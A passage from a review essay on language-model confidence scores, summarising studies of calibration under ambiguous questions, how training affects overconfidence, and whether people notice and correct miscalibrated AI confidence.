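The third is that nobody can observe how uncertain a model ought to be about a single answer, so researchers have to judge the scores by whether answers are correct. For open-ended text, correctness is also hard to establish. Some studies count an answer as correct when its wording overlaps enough with a reference answer, and others ask another language model to decide. Changing the required overlap can change which uncertainty method ranks best. This is a serious problem for essays and medical advice, but a much smaller one for invoice totals or arithmetic. Testing calibration also doesn't require knowing the true uncertainty of each answer.

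### Questions with several valid answers

When a question has only one right answer, variation between a model's answers is a sign of missing knowledge. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, show why this stops working when several answers are valid. They compare the model's distribution of answers, *p*, with a true distribution, *p\**, and split the total uncertainty into two parts:

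total uncertainty = H(p\*) + KL(p\* ‖ p)

H(*p\**) is the spread among the valid answers, which remains however accurate the model is. KL(*p\** ‖ *p*) is the gap between the true distribution and the model's, which is the part a user wants to know.

With one right answer, H(*p\**) is zero and the gap is −ln of the probability the model gives that answer. If no answer gets more than 40%, the gap is at least −ln 0.4, or 0.92, so widely spread answers guarantee a large gap in this case. But if the model divides its answers equally between two drugs, the gap is zero when both are valid and equally common treatments, and ln 2, or 0.69, when only one is valid. The model's answers are the same either way, so no score calculated from them alone can distinguish the two cases.

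To test this, Tomov and colleagues estimated the true distributions from how often each valid answer appears with the question's keywords in English Wikipedia. For a question asking for one component of the fire triangle, the counts were 31 for heat, 32 for fuel and 25 for oxygen. They prepared 468 questions from the MAQA collection and 2,553 from AmbigQA, and compared them with TriviaQA, where each question has one right answer. They tested two versions each of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 14B. The table gives the probability that a score correctly ranks two questions by the size of the gap, so 0.5 is again no better than chance.

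| Method | TriviaQA | MAQA | AmbigQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Disagreement among three different models | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |
| Small neural network reading the model's internal values | 0.69–0.80 | 0.56–0.64 | 0.61–0.62 |

On the most ambiguous questions, many of the scores tended to be higher where they should have been lower. But these results probably exaggerate the problem for an ordinary user. Someone who asks for one component of the fire triangle wants a valid component, and doesn't care whether the model would name heat, fuel and oxygen in the same proportions as they appear on Wikipedia.

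In *Why Don't You Know?*, Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) counted any valid answer as correct, which is closer to what users want. They wrote 539 sets of three related questions: one with a single right answer, one with several valid answers, and one that leaves out information needed to answer it. For questions with missing information, only a request for clarification counted as correct. They tested 16 uncertainty methods on GPT-4.1 and four open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters.

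Their measure shows how much the remaining answers improve as the system withholds the least certain ones. Zero is no better than withholding answers at random, and 1 is as good as knowing which answers are wrong. These are averages over the five models:

| Method | One right answer | Several valid answers | One right answer, mixed with unclear questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability of the whole answer | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
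| Semantic entropy | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Stated confidence | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.42 |

All 16 methods did worse when questions had several valid answers or were unclear. If a question has four equally good answers, a model that knows them all may give each a probability of 25%, so a valid answer looks doubtful and users would reject it. If a question is unclear, the model usually picks one interpretation and answers consistently, so the score is too high and users would accept an unfounded answer.

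Even so, the scores remained well above zero, so they still helped identify bad answers. The performance of stated confidence also varied greatly between models. When questions had several valid answers, it remained competitive for GPT-4.1 but failed badly for Llama 3.3 70B. Goloburda and colleagues didn't test models that reason at length before answering.

Ambiguity is common in ordinary questions. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) used 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, a dataset built from search questions, and 575 of them were ambiguous, with an average of about 4.3 interpretations each. The paper finds that language models can recognise ambiguity but rarely ask for clarification, so a user may see a confident answer to a question they didn't mean to ask.

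### How training rewards confident answers

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues compare language models to students who guess in an exam. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, so guessing is always better than admitting ignorance. The researchers repeated the argument in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026). The people who rate answers for training add to the problem because they often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025).

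In a talk also called *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Vempala proposes giving 1 point for a right answer, 0 for expressing uncertainty and a negative score for an error. If an error loses 3 points, answering has a better expected score than expressing uncertainty only when the chance of being right is above 75%. This removes the reward for wild guesses, but the model still needs a way to identify which of its answers are likely to be wrong.

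In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems, rewarding only right answers, and tested it on problems from a 2024 competition. Training made the model more accurate, but also raised its average confidence from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Its overconfidence, measured as ECE over only the groups of answers where confidence exceeded accuracy, rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

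They attribute this to the reward, which depends only on the total probability of correct solutions and so does not penalize a model for putting all its probability on one. On an unfamiliar problem, the model may put just as much probability on a wrong solution. They claim to prove that the best possible model must concentrate on a single solution. That is too strong, because spreading probability over several correct solutions earns the same reward, but concentration did increase in the experiment.

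Training can also reward accurate confidence. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) describes a method called RLCR, in which the model gives an answer and a confidence *q*. RLCR subtracts a penalty from the reward, equal to (1 − *q*)² if the answer is right and *q*² if it is wrong. The average penalty is always lowest when the stated confidence matches the model's actual chance of being right. If the model is right 70% of the time, the average penalty is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21 for stating 70% and 0.30 for stating 100%.

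Training for calibration must still reward right answers. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) warns that a model rewarded only for calibration may learn to answer wrongly, since a wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0% is perfectly calibrated. Ma and colleagues found that RLCR, which uses both rewards, improved calibration but made the model less accurate than ordinary training did. Their method rewards the reasoning and the stated confidence separately. Across five mathematics tests, it reduced the original model's ECE from 0.435 to 0.128 and matched the accuracy of ordinary training.

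Better calibration didn't always make the scores informative about individual answers. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) found that on programming tasks, models trained with either method still stated only a few different confidence values, and used the same ones for right and wrong answers. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) gives a likely reason. This kind of training can reward only the numbers a model writes, so a model that nearly always writes 95% rarely gets feedback on 40%. As a remedy, *On the Pitfalls* proposes changing the model's usual range of stated values before the main training, and *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* proposes replacing the written number with an output that training can adjust directly.

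### Classifiers trained on labelled answers

Labelled answers add information about correctness that the model's own answers lack. Mbacke, Belbahri and Loaiza-Ganem (2026), in *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models*, point out that a company should already be testing a model on labelled questions before using it, and can reuse those questions to improve its confidence scores. Their method finds the 20 labelled questions most similar to a new one and checks how often the model answered them correctly. A simple classifier then combines that accuracy rate with existing uncertainty scores to estimate the chance that the new answer is right.

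They tested the method on three sizes of GPT-4.1 and four sets of questions. Its AUROC was higher than that of the existing scores in 11 of the 12 combinations, but never by more than about 0.07 over the best of them. Calibration improved more. For the largest model on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, ECE was 0.325 for P(true) and 0.040 for the classifier. AUROC was 0.63 for P(true), 0.77 for the best score based on repeated answers and 0.78 for the classifier. Without repeated answers, the classifier scored only 0.67, so the supposedly internal scores based on those answers supplied much of its useful information.

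This result is good evidence against the claim that language-model scores can't be made useful. It isn't an argument against the demand for outside evidence, because *Position* itself recommends classifiers like this. The method requires many labelled questions similar to the ones users will ask, and someone has to train a new classifier for each task.

A classifier could also lower the score for Sydney if the model had often been wrong about other capitals. Mbacke and colleagues don't report results for self-consistent errors, but Tan and colleagues do for a different kind of classifier, which uses a model's internal values. Its AUROC on these errors was between 0.75 and 0.86 when it was trained and tested on the same kind of questions. Adding a similar classifier that used a second model's internal values raised this to between 0.81 and 0.93. The second model helps because different models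 often make different mistakes. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent error.

### Reporting the model's own uncertainty faithfully

Yona and colleagues propose a more modest goal they call faithful uncertainty. A model would express confidence only if it would probably give the same answer again, and doubt if it might give a conflicting one. This would require information only about the model itself, not about whether the answer is true. If each answer in a group has a 60% chance of being right, the model could offer them as possibilities instead of withholding them all, which would avoid the loss of right answers in Yona and colleagues' simulation.

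This would help when a model gives an answer in only six of ten runs but presents it as fact, because a faithful statement of doubt would prompt the user to check. But in the example with Sydney, the model gives the same answer every time, so a faithful statement would express confidence and leave the user no better off than an agreement score of 1 would. Yona and colleagues accept this and call such errors "honest mistakes", which only better knowledge can fix.

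*Position* rejects a similar defence, that a score should report what the model believes even if the belief is wrong. It calls a score that reports confidence in a false answer "an accomplice to the error". This criticism is too harsh if the user knows that "confident" only means the model would give the same answer again, but most people would probably take it to mean the answer is likely to be true.

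Training could also make faithful uncertainty less useful. If rewarding right answers concentrates a model's output on one answer even when it is wrong, a faithful model will express confidence in more of its errors. A faithful model also needs to explain why its answers vary. When asked to name one thing a fire needs, its answers might vary between heat, fuel and oxygen, all of which are correct. Yona and colleagues therefore want models to distinguish an unclear question from a fact they can't recall. They also warn that a fixed set of training examples can teach a model to express doubt about facts it has since learned.

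### Checking the answer instead

Sceptics would rather test an answer than ask how sure the model is. *Position* recommends splitting a long text into single claims and checking each against search results or a database. Programmers can run code, and a proof checker can verify a mathematical argument. Looking up Australia's capital would expose the error about Sydney no matter how often the model repeated it. But sources can be wrong or lack the answer, a program can pass its tests and still fail on other inputs, and checking everything may take more effort than the answers are worth.

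The paper also recommends conformal prediction, which uses labelled examples to produce a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. If the underlying score often favours wrong answers, the sets have to be larger to reach 90%, so their size is a measure of how good the score is. But the guarantee only holds on average across questions. A set built from ten answers of "Sydney" would still contain only Sydney, and this question could be one of the 10% for which the set omits the right answer.

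*Position* proposes testing uncertainty methods by counting how many errors a score catches while raising false alarms on fewer than 0.1% of right answers. This test is useful for a warning system that must rarely interrupt people. It is too strict for a company that can accept checking many right answers, because a score can fail the test and still be a good guide to which answers to check.

Whether an imperfect score gives false assurance depends on how much checking it replaces. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and the model repeats 40 of these errors every time it is asked. A user checks the 200 answers with the lowest agreement and finds the other 60 errors. Checking 200 answers at random would find only about 20, so the score is useful even though it misses every repeated error. But if the user would have checked 700 answers without a score, they would have found about 70 errors.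 Using the score, they make 500 fewer checks and miss about ten more errors. That may be acceptable if errors do little harm, but not if each one could injure a patient. The studies of language models in this section measured how scores relate to errors, but not how much less people checked after seeing the scores.

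## Do people notice a miscalibrated score and correct for it?

If the clerk with the invoices notices that the scores run too high, they can treat 0.95 as 85%. Otherwise, they will keep accepting the errors. The case for calibration is strongest if most users never notice. Moving the cut-off works only if users know the scores are too high, and exaggerated scores stop working once users find out.

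### Recognising a miscalibrated score

The photograph experiment in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) also tested whether people noticed when an AI's average confidence was 10 percentage points below or above its accuracy of 70%. After 10 practice photographs, participants learned that there were three kinds of AI (underconfident, well calibrated and overconfident) and said which kind they thought they had worked with. Only 29% of people with the underconfident AI and 26% of those with the overconfident one answered correctly, which is no better than guessing. Most participants thought the scores were about right.

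Participants had little chance of noticing the miscalibration, because they never learned which answers were correct and could only compare the AI's answers with their own. Even with feedback, 10 photographs would have been too few, because an AI that is right 80% of the time still gets three or more wrong in about a third of 10-photograph sets.

In the follow-up mentioned earlier, the researchers told another 126 people which kind of AI they had. They also gave feedback after each practice photograph and reported the AI's accuracy at the end of practice. The main task was the same as before, without feedback. The table compares people who received this information with people who did not.

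| | Underconfident AI | Overconfident AI |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised the miscalibration | 29% → 76% | 26% → 74% |
| Trust in the AI's answers (1 to 7) | 5.0 → 4.4 | 5.2 → 4.4 |
| Under-reliance rate | 83% → 80% | 73% → 80% |
| Over-reliance rate | 30% → 32% | 41% → 32% |
| Gain in accuracy (points) | 6.5 → 7.0 | 7.2 → 8.0 |

About three-quarters of participants now recognised the miscalibration, a modest share given that everyone had spent at least 10 seconds on a page that described it and had ticked a box to confirm that they understood. Their decisions did not improve significantly. People with the overconfident AI accepted fewer of its wrong answers but also rejected more of its right ones. People with the underconfident AI trusted its answers less and relied on them no more than before, even though they had been told that it was more accurate than its scores suggested.

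The help had no significant effect on people with a calibrated AI, so the others probably lost trust because they were told the scores were wrong. Li and colleagues suggest that people judge an AI as they would a colleague, and see overconfidence as arrogance and underconfidence as a lack of skill.

The wording of the warning may also have contributed. Its example of overconfidence was an AI that claims 90% and is right 70% of the time, a gap of 20 points, but the real gap was 10. Someone who took 20 points off an average score of 80% would get 60%. That is below the 65% that people achieved alone, so they would conclude that the AI was not worth following. A warning that gave the real gap might have worked better, but the experiment didn't include one.

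### Learning from outcomes

People do much better with more practice and immediate feedback. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, had 200 people play 50 rounds in which they watched moving dots for a second, saw an AI's answer about which colour was most common, and judged whether it was right. The colours actually had equal numbers of dots, so only the AI's confidence score was of any use. The AI was right half the time, and participants learned the result after each judgement. Each person saw one of four kinds of score:

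| Kind of score | Typical score when right | Typical score when wrong | Correct judgements, rounds 1–10 | Correct judgements, rounds 41–50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 42% | 69% |

By the end, people with overconfident or underconfident scores did as well as those with standard ones. People had more trouble with reversed scores. In the last 20 rounds, 44% of the people in that group were still right no more than 60% of the time, compared with less than 15% in each of the other groups.

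Li and Steyvers describe the learning with the formula

log-odds of perceived accuracy = b + w × log-odds of stated confidence

Here *b* is the person's general trust in the AI and *w* is how strongly they respond to its scores. After each round, the person compares what they expected with what happened and adjusts both numbers. At the start, *b* was 0.62, so people typically took a stated 50% to mean about 65%. After 50 rounds with the overconfident AI, *b* had fallen to −1.9, so they took a stated 50% to mean about 13%. This was a good correction because that AI's answers at 50% were nearly always wrong.

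This is strong evidence that people can correct scores that are consistently too high or too low. But the task was unusually easy to learn because the scores separated right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly. The design implies an AUROC above 0.99, while most of the language models discussed earlier had AUROCs between 0.5 and 0.85. Users of those models would need to see many more outcomes to learn the same correction. Participants also had no opinion of their own to weigh against the AI's. Li and Steyvers expect learning to be harder when feedback is late or missing.

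### A few confident errors

Users may also overcorrect when scores are briefly wrong and then recover. Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) studied this in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, using a betting game of 60 rounds. In each round, players saw a question, an AI's answer and its confidence. They judged whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on their judgement and then learned the result. The questions were about invented facts, so nobody could look up the answers.

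The AI was normally right 70% of the time, with scores between 45% and 85% on right answers and between 20% and 55% on wrong ones. A player who accepted every answer with a score of at least 45% and rejected the rest would have judged about 91% of answers correctly. One group saw only normal rounds. A second group had 10 normal rounds, then five wrong answers with scores between 70% and 100%, then 45 normal rounds. The second group bet 5 cents on average and judged 78% of answers correctly, compared with 7 cents and 89% in the first group. After the five errors, the second group won 4.0 cents per round, while the first group won 5.2. Five right answers with scores between 10% and 40% reduced winnings slightly less, to 4.2 cents per round.

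The researchers then varied the number of confident errors:

| Confident errors | Average bet, up to round 40 | Average bet, after round 40 | Correct judgements, up to round 40 | Correct judgements, after round 40 | Winnings per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6¢ | 6.8¢ | 92% | 92% | 5.3¢ |
| 1 | 6.2¢ | 6.4¢ | 87% | 88% | 4.8¢ |
| 3 | 5.9¢ | 5.9¢ | 84% | 82% | 5.0¢ |
| 5 | 5.4¢ | 5.3¢ | 86% | 90% | 4.0¢ |
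| 7 | 5.5¢ | 5.5¢ | 80% | 86% | 3.7¢ |
| 9 | 5.6¢ | 5.8¢ | 72% | 84% | 2.9¢ |

A single confident error had no clear effect on bets. After five errors, players' judgement had almost recovered by the last 20 rounds, but they still placed smaller bets. Players won or lost the amount they bet, so anyone more likely to be right than wrong would have earned more on average by betting the full 10 cents. After nine errors, their judgement also stayed worse for longer.

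The players had good reason to be cautious, since they did not know that the fault was temporary. So does a user who has just seen a real system make five confident errors in a row. But the distrust outlasts the fault and spreads to other kinds of question. When the confident errors were only in mathematics questions or only in trivia questions, bets fell by 0.94 cents on the affected type and by 0.53 cents on the other. A company whose invoice reader fails on one supplier's invoices could therefore find that its clerks distrust the scores on every supplier's invoices.

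### The reader's own confidence

Without feedback, people can check a score only against their own opinion, but the AI's scores can influence that opinion. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, gave 270 people the census income task that Zhang and colleagues used. Participants made 40 predictions alone, then 40 with an AI, then 40 alone again, and stated their confidence each time. When working with the AI, they stated their confidence before seeing its answer. The AI was right on 80% of its cases, and its average confidence was also about 80%.

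Participants' average confidence moved towards the AI's in the second stage and was still closer to it in the third than at the start. Some people became more confident and others less. The AI's scores fit its own accuracy but not the participants', who were right only 64% of the time without help. During the second stage, 201 of the 270 participants were overconfident but less confident than the AI, so moving closer to it made them more overconfident. Among people who used the AI as an adviser, those whose own confidence was worse calibrated rejected more of its correct answers and made less accurate final decisions.

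Every participant saw the AI's scores, so the experiment can't fully separate the scores' influence from the effect of practice. But it randomly assigned some participants to receive feedback after each prediction. Their confidence moved less, and by the third stage it was no longer significantly closer to the AI's than at the start. In the blood-cell experiment, cautious scores made novices' estimates less extreme, which supports the idea that scores influence people's own confidence.

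An overconfident AI might therefore be hard to detect because it makes its users overconfident as well. Someone who has become 85% sure of their own answers may see nothing odd in an AI that shows 90%. No experiment described here tested this directly.

### Confident accusations

People sometimes discount a confident score for reasons unrelated to its calibration. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) asked 373 people whether written statements about events such as car accidents and operations were true. With each statement, participants saw a fictitious AI lie detector's verdict on a scale from certain lie to certain truth, and gave their own on the same scale. The researchers told some participants that the AI was 54% accurate and others 89%, and chose its verdicts to match the stated accuracy.

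When the AI's verdict was "lie", people's verdicts were on average 19 points closer than the AI's to the truthful end of a 100-point scale. When its verdict was "truth", theirs were only 5 points closer to the lying end. The gap grew with the AI's confidence when the verdict was "lie", but did not change significantly when it was "truth". Part of the growth is arithmetic, since someone who put every statement at the midpoint would be about 5 points from a hesitant verdict and 45 from a confident one. The same arithmetic applies to verdicts of "truth", though, so people seem to have resisted confident accusations in particular.

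When the AI was accurate, this resistance left people less accurate than the AI. Its verdicts separated true statements from lies with an AUROC of 0.90, but people who saw them reached only 0.76. With the inaccurate AI, people reached 0.57 and the AI 0.54, not a significant difference. Participants adjusted for the AI's accuracy, but far too little. They moved its accusations 22 points towards the truthful end of the scale when it was barely better than chance, and still 17 points when it was right 89% of the time.

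Loconte and colleagues suggest that people assume honesty by default and are reluctant to accuse anyone of lying. People who thought they were better than the AI at spotting lies also strayed further from its verdicts. The harm done by false accusations can justify requiring more confidence before calling a statement a lie, but it doesn't make the statement more likely to be true. Recalibrating the lie detector would not remove this resistance.

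### Numbers, hedges and explanations

Chatbots often express doubt in words. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them search the internet. Three groups also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was wrong on four of the eight. For two of these groups, a random half of the answers began with a hedge, either first-person ("I'm not sure, but...") or impersonal ("It's unclear, but...").

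| Group | Agreed with the AI | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 81% | 64% |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 78% | 68% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 75% | 73% |
| No AI | – | 74% |

Only the first-person hedges made a significant difference. They didn't indicate which answers were wrong, but they helped because this AI was wrong half the time, so any reason to check its answers was useful. They also seem to have made people more careful with answers that had no hedge. When such an answer was wrong, 44% of people in the first-person group got the question right, compared with 33% of people who never saw hedges.

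Random hedges could do harm if the AI were more accurate. In the first-person group, a hedge reduced people's accuracy by 3 points when the AI was right and raised it by about 8 when the AI was wrong, so random hedges help only if the AI is right less than about 74% of the time. For impersonal hedges, the loss was about 12 points and the gain 15, which lowers the limit to about 57%. These limits are rough because they come from small differences on eight questions.

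*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found that explaining the AI's uncertainty didn't improve on giving a number alone. The 208 participants saw eight claims, each with an AI's verdict of true or false, a certainty percentage and two source texts. One group saw only this, a second also saw an explanation of the verdict, and a third saw an explanation of the uncertainty, such as a conflict between the sources. Participants could use the verdict or ask for more research. The three groups used 54%, 58% and 52% of the verdicts, respectively, and the differences were not significant.

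The percentage itself influenced people, who used 63% of high-certainty verdicts and 47% of low-certainty ones, even though the researchers had chosen claims on which high-certainty verdicts were right no more often. The percentage was also hard to interpret. One correct verdict of "false" came with a certainty of 31%, but a 31% probability that the claim was false would make "true" the better verdict.

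Even so, participants used 73% of the right verdicts and only 36% of the wrong ones, probably because they could read the sources. They reported using the sources in 68% of their decisions and the certainty in 31%. Every group had the sources, so the experiment can't show how much worse people would have done without them.

Explanations can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), explanations raised participants' average confidence rating from 3.61 to 3.81, while their accuracy changed from 49.8% to 48.8%. The AI was right about 76% of the time, so people would have done much better by following it.

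None of these experiments compared calibrated and miscalibrated versions of the same display. They show that hedges and percentages change how much people rely on an AI, but not which format best helps people notice that its confidence is miscalibrated.

### Conditions that favour correction

The best-tested kind of error is one that always runs in the same direction. Li and Steyvers randomly assigned people to different kinds of score, and scores that were always too high or always too low were much easier to learn than reversed ones. In the betting game, the error appeared and then went away, and players were slow to adapt. None of these experiments gave people scores that were too high for one kind of case and too low for another. Distrust spread between trivia and mathematics, which suggests that people would find it hard to apply a separate correction to each kind of case, but this is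 an inference.

The evidence that prompt feedback helps people correct scores is also partly indirect. People who received it for 50 rounds learned to correct the scores, and people in the photograph experiment who received none rarely noticed a problem, but the two tasks differed in many other ways. *As Confidence Aligns* did compare people with and without feedback, but it measured their confidence in their own answers. A direct test would give two groups the same miscalibrated scores and delay the feedback for one group.

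People need many similar cases to notice miscalibration because, as calculated earlier, it takes about 85 outcomes to distinguish an actual rate of 70% from one of 80%. People who keep no records would probably need more. Li and Steyvers' participants needed fewer because their AI's scores were very informative. No experiment here varied only the number of cases.

In many workplaces, people also get feedback on only some outputs. Suppose the clerk in the first invoice example accepts the 500 fields scored 0.95 and checks the other 500. The checked fields have an average score of 0.72, and 71% of them are right, so the scores look well calibrated. The clerk has no reason to look for the 75 errors among the accepted fields and learns of them only if someone complains.

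## Can a flawed confidence score replace a flawed judgement of plausibility?

If the invoice company hid its confidence scores, the clerk would still have to decide which totals to trust, probably by accepting those that looked normal for the supplier and checking those that looked odd. People judge a chatbot's answer in much the same way when they accept it because the explanation sounds right. Removing an inflated score therefore helps only if these judgements of plausibility are better than the score.

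### How well people judge without a score

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people can tell a language model's right answers from its wrong ones by reading them. In the first experiment, 122 people each saw 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, but no confidence score, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with confidence scores based on the model's token probabilities, using the P(true) method for the trivia questions.

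| Model and questions | AUROC of people's estimates | AUROC of the model's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.59 | 0.75 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o mini, short trivia answers | 0.59 | 0.78 |

People did only slightly better than chance, and they generally overestimated the models' accuracy. Those who considered themselves knowledgeable about a subject were not significantly better at judging answers in it. The comparison may favour the models a little, because the researchers chose questions that covered the whole range of model confidence, whereas in ordinary use scores often bunch near the top.

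In a second experiment, with 179 people, the models said at the start of each answer that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure". Some answers contained only this statement, while others added a short or long explanation. People trusted answers more when they were confident or had longer explanations. But longer explanations didn't help them find the errors, as AUROC was 0.54 with a long explanation and 0.57 with none.

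The wording in this experiment was unrelated to the model's confidence. To estimate the effect of wording that reflected that confidence, the researchers kept only the ratings where the two happened to match. In this subset, people's estimates were better calibrated than in the first experiment and better at separating right answers from wrong ones, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate.

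Like the participants in the income experiment by Zhang and colleagues, these participants had little knowledge of their own to rely on. Across the multiple-choice experiments, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions.

All three models are old, and nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with newer ones. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, provide a partial update. They showed 125 high school graduates answers from DeepSeek R1, a model that reasons at length before answering. The problems came from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam, and half of the answers were right. Each person judged eight answers, and each group of 25 people saw a different kind of explanation:

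| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60% | 54% | 0.53 |
| Argument for the answer | 74% | 58% | 0.58 |
| The model's full reasoning | 75% | 54% | 0.61 |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66% | 51% | 0.58 |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 0.60 |

For a yes-or-no judgement, AUROC with ties counted as half is the average of the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected. By this measure, people judged DeepSeek R1's answers about as poorly as the earlier participants judged the older models' answers.

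### Explanations that make wrong answers sound right

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade people whether or not the answer is correct, but in their study, people who saw the full reasoning accepted more right answers and no more wrong ones. The one-sided argument increased acceptance of both, mainly of right answers. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the differences in how many of these they accepted could easily be due to chance.

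There is stronger evidence that arguments can make people's judgement worse in *Arguments that Alter Minds* (Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues, 2025). The researchers took 100 common-sense questions, each with a right and a wrong answer, and had GPT-4o write arguments for and against each answer. People then rated how plausible the answers were, from 1 to 5:

| What people saw | Right answers | Wrong answers | Difference |
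|---|---|---|---|
| No argument | 4.2 | 2.4 | 1.9 |
| Argument for | 3.9 | 2.8 | 1.0 |
| Argument against | 3.0 | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| Both | 3.5 | 2.3 | 1.2 |

Seeing an argument for an answer raised people's plausibility ratings if the answer was wrong and lowered them if it was right. Palta and colleagues suggest that people start to doubt something obvious when someone argues for it. The ratings without arguments came from different people in an earlier study, which may explain part of the difference.

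Seeing both sides seemed to help with the exam problems but not with the common-sense questions. This could be because people know a lot about everyday situations, so an argument can distract them from a good first impression, whereas they don't have a good first impression of a physics problem they can't solve.

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior* (2026) reports that explanations raised people's confidence much more than their accuracy, as in an experiment described earlier. When 28 people predicted how GPT-4 would answer related questions, seeing its explanations raised their confidence from 3.2 to 4.4 out of 5, but their accuracy only from 61% to 63%.

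Arguments don't always have this effect. *Confirmation bias* (2025) found that people became more accurate after consulting a language model, and that seeing its arguments did not significantly change the probability they gave to the right answer. After consulting the model, they were right 71% of the time. The model was right 75% of the time, so they would have done slightly better by always following it.

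When an AI is usually wrong, its advice can lead people to give an answer when they would otherwise have sensibly said "I don't know". The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* describes an experiment by Capraro, Marcoccia and colleagues in which access to AI advice reduced "I don't know" responses from 44% to 3%. Accuracy fell from 27% to 9%, while confidence rose from 30% to 76%. Plausible errors can therefore do considerable harm, but these figures don't measure how often people meet them in ordinary use.

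### Confidence that people infer for themselves

Hiding a score doesn't stop people from using the confidence heuristic, because they also infer confidence from an AI's behaviour. *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* (Colombatto and Fleming, 2026) reports seven experiments on this. In one, 113 participants watched a robot and another person choose which of two noisy images contained a faint pattern. After each choice, the participants estimated the chooser's confidence from 0 to 100.

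People inferred more confidence from faster choices, and from easier choices when those were correct. They rated the robot's confidence at 54 on average and the other person's at 46, although the researchers had generated both sets of choices in the same way. The difference was smaller in a quiz about countries' populations, where the averages were 63 for an algorithm and 59 for a person. There was no significant overall difference in a task that involved recognising emotions in faces. In another experiment, people were more likely to change their answer when they thought the advice came from an algorithm.

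Prior beliefs about accuracy explain at least part of this effect. Colombatto and Fleming had people watch two algorithms, one right 79% of the time and the other 54%. Both algorithms were then right 65% of the time, but people still judged the previously better one to be more confident, 59 to 55. A system with a good reputation may therefore seem confident even on a question it gets wrong.

Speed may have a different effect when people read a chatbot's answers. *Worth the Wait* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) studied a French government website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous chatbots. The site sometimes showed a stored answer all at once instead of displaying a new one as the model wrote it. Among votes that picked a winner, the same text won 57% when it appeared gradually and 29% when it appeared at once. Voters were also more likely to call it incorrect when it appeared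 at once.

The time doesn't seem to explain this, because answers that took longer to write did not win noticeably more often. Whatever the reason, the way the text appeared affected how correct it seemed, even though it was unrelated to whether the text was true.

### A worked comparison

An example shows when a flawed score is better than a judgement of plausibility. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 700 are right. Accepting a right answer gains 1, accepting a wrong one loses 2, and rejecting an answer changes nothing.

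A reader who judges by plausibility accepts 90% of the right answers and 75% of the wrong ones. That is 630 right and 225 wrong answers, worth 630 − 2 × 225 = 180. A reader who uses a confidence score with a well-placed cut-off accepts 80% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones, worth 560 − 2 × 120 = 320. The second reader accepts 70 fewer right answers, but also 105 fewer wrong ones.

Now suppose the scores are inflated and the user takes them at face value. The threshold rule is to accept an answer if it has more than a two-thirds chance of being right. Many wrong answers now score above this level, so the user accepts 95% of the right answers and 85% of the wrong ones, for a total value of 665 − 2 × 255 = 155. The inflated scores rank the answers as well as before, but taking them at face value is worse than judging by plausibility.

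The user could also accept only answers that pass both tests. If the two tests make independent errors, 72% of right answers pass both (0.9 × 0.8), as do 30% of wrong ones (0.75 × 0.4). The value is then 504 − 2 × 90 = 324, only 4 more than with the score alone. If every answer that passes the score test also looks plausible, adding the plausibility test leaves the value at 320.

Other kinds of overlap would make more difference. Among the answers that the score passes, the plausibility test helps most if it rejects only wrong ones, which makes the combination worth 470, and does the most harm if it rejects only right ones, which makes it worth 250. A user can't tell which case applies from the two tests' acceptance rates alone.

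The best choice also depends on how bad an error is:

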